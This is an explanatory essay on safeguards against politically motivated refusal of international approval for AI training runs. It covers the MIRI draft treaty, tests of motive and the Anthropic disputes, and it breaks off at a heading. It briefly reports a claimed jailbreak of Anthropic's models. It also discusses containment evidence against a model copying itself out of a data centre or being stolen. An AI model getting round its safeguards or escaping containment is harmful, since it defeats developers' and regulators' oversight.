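# Safeguards against politically motivated refusal of AI training approval: written reasons, recusal, equal treatment and appeal

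## How one state could block another's training run

Two-key approval is a proposed way of governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A developer may begin a large training run, meaning the computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, only if both its own state's regulator (the national key) and an international body (the international key) agree. Advocates of such schemes want to stop governments from approving dangerous systems built by their own firms. But the international key also gives foreign officials a say over a rival's most valuable projects, and officials who want to slow a rival down can cite safety as easily as those with real safety concerns.

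A refusal counts as politically motivated if the reviewers would have decided differently for an applicant of another nationality or from a state with which they had no rivalry. The same test applies to delays and onerous conditions. Long-standing legal rules against this kind of abuse require decision-makers to give written reasons, meet deadlines, step aside when they have an interest in the outcome, treat applicants from different states alike, and answer to an independent panel on appeal. Trade, investment, aviation, chemical weapons, sanctions and seabed law each contain some of these rules. As of December 2026, no international body approved training runs, so most of the evidence about whether the rules would work has to come from those older regimes and a few draft AI treaties.

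### Why ask permission before training

Developers train a modern AI model by running data through a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and adjusting them until the model's outputs improve. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The clearest published example of a treaty that would require international permission for training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including the first large training, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by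 reward). A developer who only wants to improve an existing model may therefore need permission too.

Regulators of most products test the finished article. One reason Scher and colleagues give for regulating AI earlier is that nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but they limit computation because it can be counted. They add that once a dangerous model exists, the authorities must control its use as well as its making, which requires more invasive controls than a limit on training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also points to theft, since a thief can copy a finished model before any regulator has decided what to do about it. He compares advance approval with the permission that regulators already require for certain high-risk biological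 experiments and for rocket launches. The developer would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant does.

The burden would fall on few firms, at least if the threshold stays high. Belfield expects that only a handful of companies will attempt frontier runs, once or twice a year each, and that they will do a lot of internal planning for each run anyway.

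When approval is required before training starts, the reviewer has no model to examine, only plans, code, data and security commitments. A refusal therefore rests on a forecast, and if the run never takes place, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

A national regulator could give permission for training runs on its own. Belfield describes how this national key might develop out of existing rules. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. The case for adding an international key starts from doubts about the national regulator, which answers to a government that wants its own firms to win. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and reports the usual arguments: harm from AI crosses borders, the hardware supply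 chain is global, and competition between states could lead all of them to neglect safety. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September 2026 that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This gives a rough idea of how much a rival could gain from a refusal. If frontier training runs required a licence, a US developer whose application was delayed for six months while its Chinese competitors trained would lose most or all of its lead, and a later ruling in its favour would not restore it.

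### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sorts training runs by size. Anyone may train with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and the authorities may monitor them. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP if they further train a model that predates the agreement. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The 10^24 limit is slightly below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

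Article III sets up an Executive Council, which decides policy by consensus and at first consists only of the United States and China. It also sets up a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work under a Director-General. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them. Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

Article IV sets out the approval procedure. Suppose a US company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Before training starts, the US government must report the run to the Technical Body and include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. Technical Body staff get supervised access to the data and may request any further documents. They also agree in advance on small changes that the company may make during the run. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit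 the facility. They check that the code uses only methods on a Whitelist, the Technical Body's register of approved techniques, and they must approve in writing before training may begin. Either side may withhold its approval or require modifications. During training, the Technical Body may monitor the run, request copies of the model at intermediate stages, and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

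The draft has no separate step for a national regulator's licence. For the US company, the American inspector in effect gives national approval and the Chinese inspector gives international approval. For a Chinese company, the roles reverse. A company in India or France would face two foreign inspectors, and its own government would have no say in the decision unless it won a seat on the Council. The US and China can each retaliate against an unjustified refusal by refusing the other's companies, which may restrain them both, but India and France have no such means of retaliation.

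Articles III and IV give a Council member other ways to obstruct a training run besides withholding a signature. Its inspector can demand modifications that make the run slower or less useful. Its government can veto the addition of a new technique to the Whitelist, which prevents every run that depends on that technique without refusing any individual run. It can also veto the special permissions that Article IV allows for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that the Director-General considers safe, some of which could go above the 10^24 limit. The developer's home state has much less power. If the Technical Body denies or pauses a run, Article III appears to let the United States veto that decision, but the veto does not apply to an inspector's refusal to sign, because that is not a decision of the Technical Body.

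Nothing in either article obliges an inspector to explain a refusal. Article IV names one ground on which the Technical Body may deny a run, failure to give its staff sufficient access to data, and leaves even that to its discretion. The Whitelist check supplies a criterion of sorts, but a run that passes it can still fail to get a signature. Approval must be in writing. Refusal need not be, and since Article IV sets no time limit either, an inspector can refuse simply by never signing. The contrast with another part of the same draft is odd. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the text, Article XII allows states in extreme cases to take cyber or military action against facilities developing superintelligence, and obliges them to state their reasoning clearly and publicly when they do. A government would thus owe the world an explanation for bombing a data centre, and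 would owe nobody an explanation for keeping it idle. (Article XI does let a state raise a dispute and gives the other side five days to respond, though the Executive Council serves as the arbitrator.)

This is probably less of an oversight than it looks. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and they think a wrong approval could contribute to human extinction, while a wrong refusal would stop somebody from training a medium-sized model. Anyone who accepts those stakes will want it to be easy to stop a training run. They also wrote for the United States and China, and they observe that each will assume the other is hiding chips. If an inspector had to persuade a third party before refusing a run, neither government would get the assurance it wanted.

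The modest size of the runs also limits what a rival could gain from abusing the draft, since neither side could train at the frontier anyway. But the special permissions may cover larger runs, including commercially valuable ones. A fixed FLOP threshold also permits more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would do what had previously taken 2.7 × 10^25. The draft restricts research to prevent this, but nobody can say how well that would work. Under a treaty with a higher ceiling, each refusal could do considerably more damage. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals that place the main regulatory threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Their own proposal would let a network of national AI safety institutes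 pause development, so a rival's objection might arrive when the developer had already spent much of its money.

### Certifying states instead of runs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of reviewing individual training runs. It would set minimum standards and assess whether each state had adopted them in law and could enforce them. In one version, national regulators would license AI firms, large data centres and the development of models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. A developer would deal only with its own regulator, and no foreign inspector would read its code.

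Participating states would enforce the certificate through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The model is civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and audits states, and each government decides which countries' aircraft to admit. For example, the US aviation regulator assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not.

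Belfield proposes a similar scheme, enforced through control of chip exports. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards and check compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, participating states could not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. Chips go out of date within a few years at most, so a state could not protect itself by stockpiling them. The plan differs from that of Trager and colleagues in that the agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor firms and facilities as well as national rules, though Belfield describes the difference as a spectrum. The developer's own regulator would still grant permission to train.

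Under either plan, an international refusal applies to a state. State B could not object to just one inconvenient project in State A; it would have to persuade other members that State A's whole regulatory system was inadequate. That system would be assessed against common standards and compared with those of other countries, which makes an invented objection harder to sustain. But a successful abuse would do far more damage than the refusal of a single run, which stops one developer's project. If a state were refused a certificate, all its AI firms could lose their foreign customers and their supply of chips.

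Trager and colleagues recommend a board and decision procedures that would guard against states using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. The board would have seats for states at the AI frontier, states behind it, technical experts and civil society. They suggest it might reserve places for whichever states are most advanced at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does. They worry as much about espionage as about obstruction, since some governments might use monitoring to learn what the best firms in rival states can do. Their main answer is to keep inspection under national control. The MIRI draft would allow much more exposure. Foreign inspectors would work inside the training facility, though they could not take data out of it, and the Technical Body would share information about declared runs with both the US and Chinese governments.

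Jurisdictional certification shows that a country has a competent regulator and adequate laws, but it doesn't show that the regulator was strict with a national champion on a particular run. Governments that already suspect each other of cheating may insist on inspecting each run themselves, so the design with more room for abuse may also be the only one that rivals would sign. Belfield doubts that they would sign together at all, and thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is more likely. No Chinese reviewer could then block an American run, but China would have no say in the decisions that kept advanced chips from its developers.

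### The position in December 2026

Governments have spent much of 2026 discussing international oversight of AI, but none of the bodies they have set up can stop a training run. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the two that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all countries. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, and its organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online.

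Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai on July 16 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its declared aims are cooperation and global governance that keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and they do not include approving training runs. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China says the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries.

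Demand for something stronger grew in the autumn. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and the heads of several competing companies backed the idea without offering details. On September 22 the Dutch government published an appeal in which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on November 23, urging states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier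 systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*). This is closer to what Trager and colleagues proposed than to inspectors with the power to refuse a training run, though a body set up to maintain common baselines and methods could later acquire that power.

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most, remain far apart. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). But at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules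 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026). A day later the US Treasury Secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither the incident channel nor the principle on military decisions limits what either government can train. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist, and the American position in November 2026 suggests that it still does not.

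### State A and State B

Suppose states did find the will to create an international body that could approve or refuse individual training runs. A developer in State A applies to train a large model. State A's regulator studies the application, questions the developer about its security and approves the run. The application then goes to the international body, where one of the reviewers comes from State B, A's main rival in AI. State B's leading developer is a few months behind.

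The reviewer from State B finds the containment evidence insufficient. This evidence is the developer's case that, during training, the model could not copy itself out of the data centre and nobody could steal it. The international body adopts the reviewer's view and refuses the run.

The reviewer may be right that the evidence is insufficient. Methods of evaluating AI models are immature, as Scholefield and colleagues stress, and some of the proposals they reviewed require developers to offer positive evidence of safety. Under those proposals, insufficient evidence is a proper ground for refusal. But a hostile reviewer could give the same ground for almost any application, because no developer can rule out every way a model might escape or be stolen. State B's developer gains time whether the objection is sincere or not. Unless the international body has to say what was missing from the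 evidence, State A's regulator, which read the same file and came to the opposite conclusion, cannot tell whether it overlooked a flaw or State B just wanted the run stopped.

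## Telling a political refusal from a safety refusal

A reviewer from State B rejects State A's containment evidence. The refusal is politically motivated if the reviewer would have approved the same file, with the same facts relevant to the treaty's safety criteria, if the applicant had a different nationality or the two states were not rivals.

That assumption matters because a developer's nationality can be tied to relevant facts. State A may have a law that lets its army take over any model, or a poor record of preventing theft from data centres. A reviewer can fairly count such facts against State A's developer if the treaty makes them relevant and the reviewer would count the same facts against a developer from any other state.

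A refusal can meet the definition even if the reviewer believes the stated reasons, as may happen when a reviewer reads a rival's file more suspiciously than a friend's. A rule limited to what lawyers call pretext, which is giving a lawful reason to hide the real one, would miss such refusals.

### Refusals that look the same

State A's developer might receive the same letter if the reviewer had overlooked an annex, refused every applicant, or wanted to protect the sales of a company in their own country. These cases differ in how the reviewer would have treated the same file from another state.

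| Why the reviewer refused State A's developer | Same file from State C, a friendly state | Same file from State B's own developer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Refuses | Refuses |
| General over-caution | Refuses | Refuses |
| Commercial protectionism | Refuses | Approves |
| Rivalry with State A | Approves | Approves |
| Security judgement about State A | Approves, unless State C poses the same danger | Approves, unless State B poses the same danger |

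A reviewer who objects by mistake will usually drop the objection when somebody points out the error. If the developer shows the reviewer the missing annex and the reviewer promptly finds a new objection, an innocent mistake becomes a less likely explanation. Over-caution affects many files, including those of State B's own developer. Scher and colleagues, who fear a wrong approval far more than a wrong refusal, might not consider over-caution a fault.

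Protectionism falls within the definition because the reviewer would have approved a company from State B. But it is easy to miss, because someone who compared only the foreign applicants would find State A's developer treated no worse than State C's and might conclude that the reviewer was even-handed.

The last two rows of the table are nearly identical, and they cause the most trouble. A reviewer may have good reason to think that State A's army will use the model to break into State B's power grid. If the treaty allows the body to consider military misuse, and the reviewer points to evidence that would sink any applicant (a contract with the army, say), this is a security judgement and the definition does not condemn it. If the objection comes down to State A growing stronger, it is rivalry, however sincerely the reviewer fears the result. Sincerity can't draw the line, so the treaty's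 criteria have to. A treaty that forbids runs posing "unacceptable risk", without saying risk of what or to whom, would let the reviewer put either reason under the same heading. (State B might also invoke a security exception, a clause that lets a state depart from its obligations altogether, which raises separate problems.)

### Delay, impossible conditions and requests for secrets

A state can slow a rival down without refusing approval. Its reviewer can ask for another test, then question the method, then ask for the raw results. Each request may be sensible on its own, but if each round takes a week, 26 rounds use up a six-month lead.

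The reviewer can also approve the run on a condition that nobody could meet, such as proof that the model cannot escape by any route. This looks more reasonable on paper than a refusal, and the developer appears to be the one who failed. It helps to ask whether State B's developer, or anyone else, has ever met the same condition.

Requests for code and data are harder to judge, because safety reviewers need some of this material. The MIRI draft lets its Technical Body request documents and half-trained models, and a reviewer from State B could pass what they learned from these to State B's developer. If State A's developer declined to hand over the material, the body could refuse the run for insufficient access, and the developer would appear uncooperative on the record. So each request should be judged by whether the reviewer needs the material to answer a specific safety question. For example,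 a reviewer assessing the risk of theft needs to inspect the developer's security measures but does not need a copy of what they protect.

### Three tests of motive

Reviewers seldom write down that they wanted to hurt a rival, and their decisions often have more than one motive. Courts and tribunals handle this in several ways, and they disagree most when motives are mixed. Two versions of State A's application illustrate the problem. In the "borderline file", the containment evidence could justify either approval or refusal. The reviewer cares mainly about safety, but a wish to help State B's developer tips the decision towards refusal. In the "hopeless file", the reviewer mostly wants to hold State A back, but the evidence is so poor that anybody would have refused.

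American courts apply a but-for test to claims that the government punished someone for speaking out. Judge Rita Lin described the steps in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The complainant must first show that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in the government's action. The government must then show that it would have done the same thing without the bad motive, not just that it could have.

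If the same test is applied to rivalry instead of speech, the refusal of the borderline file is overturned, because the body would have approved it but for the reviewer's loyalty to State B. The refusal of the hopeless file stands because, although the reviewer behaved badly, the body would have refused it anyway. Shifting the burden of proof to the international body matters a good deal here, because it has the other applicants' files and the reviewers' notes, and the developer doesn't.

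Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU courts can annul an act of an EU institution for **misuse of powers**. In *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, the Court of Justice said that an institution misuses its powers if its exclusive or main purpose is to achieve an end other than the one it states, or to evade a procedure that the Treaty lays down for the situation. This test can reverse both results. The refusal of the borderline file stands because its main purpose was safety, even though rivalry decided the outcome. The refusal of the hopeless file had an improper main purpose and should be overturned, at least in principle, although the body could then refuse again for the proper reason.

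Applicants seldom win on this ground. The Court requires objective, relevant and consistent evidence of the hidden purpose, and institutions rarely provide it. *Giuffrida* (1976) was an exception. The Council of the European Communities had held a supposedly open internal competition for a post to regularise the position of one particular official. The Council acknowledged this, and the Court annulled the appointment. A hostile reviewer would probably be less willing to admit the real purpose of a refusal.

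The World Trade Organization (WTO) deals with hidden motives by inferring a measure's purpose from its design. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages* (1996), its Appellate Body had to decide whether a tax protected domestic producers. It held that panels need not sort through legislators' possible reasons and should look instead at the tax's design, architecture and structure. *Chile – Alcoholic Beverages* (1999) concerned a tax of 27 per cent on spirits of up to 35 degrees of alcohol and 47 per cent on spirits above 39 degrees, with the rate rising steeply in between. The law did not mention nationality, but roughly three-quarters of Chilean production fell in the lowest band and about 95 per cent of the competing imports in the highest. Chile could not explain why its stated aims, which included raising revenue and discouraging drinking, required a jump of 20 points over four degrees, and the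 Appellate Body ruled against it.

This method gives the same answer for both of State A's files because the answer doesn't depend on the reviewer's mix of motives. But it may give no answer at all, since a single refusal has very little design to examine. It would work better on a standard. If the international body accepted only one containment method, which State B's developer already used and State A's did not, a panel could compare the rule with the danger it was meant to prevent and ask why other methods would not do.

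Of the three tests, the but-for test comes closest to the harm State A complains of, which is being refused a training run that another applicant would have been allowed. The WTO method suits conditions and technical standards, where it can reveal a bias that no individual reviewer intended. The EU test probably gives the weakest protection to borderline applications, where a rival has the most room to do harm, but it does cover officials who choose one procedure to avoid the safeguards of another. All three work better when there are similar applications to compare. With only a few frontier runs each year, there may be no close match, and statistical evidence of bias would build up slowly.

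### Two courts on the Pentagon's motive

The best recent cases for trying out these tests come from the United States. In each dispute below, a national government acted under its own law with no international reviewer, and in the two involving Anthropic it acted against an American company. The disputes are evidence of how hard it is to prove motive, but only indirect evidence of how State B would behave.

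In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without restrictions. The supply chain risk designation is meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the government had never applied it to an American company.

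Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation that same day and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He made the designation formal on March 3 under two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

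In California, Lin issued a temporary order against the government in March (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*) and gave judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She had far better evidence of motive than most applicants would have. Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and an internal memorandum attributed the increased risk partly to Anthropic behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already called such statements virtual admissions that Anthropic's speech was at least part of what annoyed the administration.

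Lin found that speech was a substantial factor, then asked whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. The government said it would, but Lin was not persuaded. The two restrictions had been in force for about two years, during which the government had granted Anthropic a security clearance and praised its work, and officials did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also told her it feared the company might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. She reasoned that, given this fear, signing the contract would not have prevented the designation, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could not explain it.

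She found other signs of pretext. In a single meeting, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. Officials kept negotiating a contract after announcing the ban. An official wrote the government's four-page justification after the government had issued two of the three measures.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation harmed the company. But Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), saw no causal connection between the two. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since it was founded, and the department had responded by awarding it a contract worth up to $200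 million. Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only when the negotiations failed. Katsas also thought the security concern was genuine. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have ruled for Anthropic because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation. She did not address the department's motive.

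The cases differed in scope, because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went much further than the designation before the appeals court. Still, the judges were looking at the same events over the same few weeks, and they disagreed about the burden of proof and how to describe the cause, both of which would matter to any international panel. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted anyway, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the designation. Anthropic had refused a contract term and criticised it publicly in a single statement, so a judge could attribute the government's reaction to either the refusal or the criticism.

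The same ambiguity could easily arise if a developer in State A refused to hand over its training code, publicly accused State B of trying to steal it, and was then denied approval. State B's reviewer could say, perhaps truthfully, that approval was denied because the developer refused to cooperate. An appeal panel that considered only that reason would never ask whether the demand for the code was fair. A but-for test in a training treaty would therefore have to cover the conditions for approval as well as the final decision.

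The European and WTO approaches might have made Anthropic's task easier. Contractors facing a ban from federal work normally get notice and a chance to respond, but the supply chain statute dispenses with both. A court looking for misuse of powers could have asked whether Hegseth chose that statute to avoid the usual procedure. A WTO-style panel would have noticed that the measures were much wider than the stated danger. As Lin pointed out in March, the President's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, which seems unrelated to sabotage of weapons systems.

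Thayer (2026) defended the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review, but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses of it. That is a fair point about whether to buy from Anthropic, and Lin did not dispute it, since she accepted that the department could choose any supplier.

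On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

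### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

While those cases were under way, the government moved against Anthropic again. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that the company now needed a licence to provide its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The order formally let Americans keep using the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. For that reason, Froman called the order tantamount to a blanket ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

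The letter cited national security authorities but, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, but it had received only verbal evidence. From a report it believed to be the source, it concluded that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws, which other companies' models would also do. An administration official gave a similar account of the trigger but a different one of its seriousness. According to the Miami Herald, the official said the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos.

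That company was reportedly Amazon. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak and its chief executive reported it to the Treasury Secretary about a day before the order. In late July it was still unclear what the technical claim was and whether any third party had checked it. The government had not published the letter, although Bloomberg had reported its contents.

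The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 and access began to return the next day, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. "Alignment" could mean that a safeguard was repaired, but it could also mean many other things.

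Critics disagreed about how much weight to give the government's earlier quarrel with the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell a safety concern from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. Rasser thought an objective observer could reasonably suspect animosity, but he based his criticism on procedure. Even if the government was right about the jailbreak, he argued, it had no settled process for checking the claim or choosing a proportionate response. Froman listed three explanations circulating at the time: the jailbreak, the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. He doubted that anyone would ever know which was decisive. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. It supported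 a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute made the process transparent and fair.

Applying a but-for test means asking what the Commerce Department would have done with the same report about a competitor's model. For a rough comparison, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, under pressure from the administration. This favours the government, because it suggests that officials were nervous about all models of this strength. But the two companies were not treated equally. OpenAI faced a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order three days after launching Fable 5 that took away a product its customers were already using. The difference might reflect dislike of Anthropic, or just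 that the jailbreak report arrived after the launch.

The design of the order, however, casts doubt on the stated safety reason. A jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner, so a restriction by nationality is poorly suited to the stated danger. The government can answer that it had no better tool. No comprehensive federal law on AI existed, and export controls by nature concern foreigners. Under the European test, this answer might hurt the government's case more than help it, because it comes close to admitting that officials used a power for something other than its purpose. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Rasser notes that nobody had settled whether export law applies when a foreigner merely uses a model that stays on American servers, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over this on June 23.

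Motive will not be any easier to judge next time, because a developer who gets an unfavourable answer under unpublished criteria can't show that the government applied them differently to somebody else. In early August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which considers the framework voluntary in name only. In July a White House official had told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, but two other people said it was dictating who could have access to the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework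 covered or who was allowed to read it.

### Nippon Steel and US Steel

Unlike the two Anthropic cases, the US Steel case involved a foreign applicant. Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for about $14.9 billion, including debt. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that screens foreign takeovers for security risks, reviewed the purchase through 2024, an election year in which both parties were courting steelworkers in Pennsylvania. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale, and Donald Trump promised to block it. In March 2024, months before the committee finished, President Biden said that US Steel should remain American-owned. The committee failed to agree in December and left the decision to Biden, who blocked the purchase on January 3, 2025, saying that Nippon Steel might act in ways that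 threatened national security.

Five months later Trump, now president, allowed it. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and gave the government a "golden share", which carries a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. Neither the buyer nor Japan's status as an ally had changed, so it seems conditions could have dealt with the stated risk, a cut in American steelmaking, all along. Biden may still have been sincere, because his administration may have judged the conditions then on offer too weak, and Nippon Steel improved its offer afterwards. His public commitment before the review ended is stronger evidence against his sincerity, because it suggests that the findings were not going to change the result.

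The buyer's nationality was a but-for cause of Biden's order in a trivial sense, as it would be of every order under the screening law, which applies only to foreign buyers. Cleveland-Cliffs, an American rival that had bid for US Steel and lost, could never have received a refusal of this kind. A more useful comparison would be with a Japanese purchase of a similar company in a year without an election, or in a state that neither party needed to win. US Steel and its Japanese buyer sued, alleging that Biden had prejudged the review to win the union's support, but Trump approved the deal before any court had ruled on Biden's motive.

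## Written reasons and deadlines

State A's developer knows only that the international body found its containment evidence insufficient. Nobody can test the motive for that refusal without knowing what the reviewers thought was missing. A duty to give reasons would require the body to state in writing the criteria, findings and evidence behind its decision. The duty also needs a deadline, because without one reviewers could avoid explaining a refusal by never deciding.

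### Two letters to State A's developer

The body could write to the developer like this:

> We have given the application careful consideration. The containment evidence is insufficient to exclude an unacceptable risk. We therefore refuse the application.

All of this may be true, but the developer can't repair its file on the strength of it. The same letter would fit the next application just as well. Here is an invented letter that does better:

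> Standard 7 requires that no single employee be able to copy the model out of the data centre unnoticed. The application does not meet this standard. Annex 4 shows that one administrator can authorise a transfer. The developer argues that its cap of 50 gigabytes a day makes theft too slow to be practical. Our engineers tested the cap and it works, but the model will occupy about 2,000 gigabytes, so a thief could copy it in 40 days, and the developer reviews its transfer logs only every 60 days. We will approve the run if the developer reviews the logs at least every 14 days and gives the reviewing team power to stop a transfer. We will check the change within five working days and will not reopen the rest of the file. One of the three reviewers dissents. She would approve the run now, because last year we approved a developer in State C that also reviewed its logs every 60 days.

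This letter states the criterion, the finding and the evidence, and responds to the developer's best argument. It also explains how to fix the defect, which the developer could probably do within days. If the developer disputes the finding, an appeal panel can check the arithmetic and the annex without repeating the whole assessment.

The dissent may be more useful to State A than the rest of the letter, because it shows how the body treated a similar applicant. A body that wanted to look unanimous would leave that paragraph out, so the treaty would have to give dissenting reviewers a right to attach their views. One argument against such a right is that reviewers whose governments can see how they voted may come under pressure at home. The EU's Court of Justice publishes no dissents. The body could leave out the dissenter's name, though with only three reviewers a government might guess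 it.

A thief could also learn from a letter this detailed how long a theft would take. The developer and its regulator need the full text, but the published version could leave out the figures. Reasons that rest on secret intelligence are a harder problem, because even the developer may not see that intelligence. The extra work should be manageable, since there are so few frontier runs that the body would have few letters to write.

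### What existing law requires

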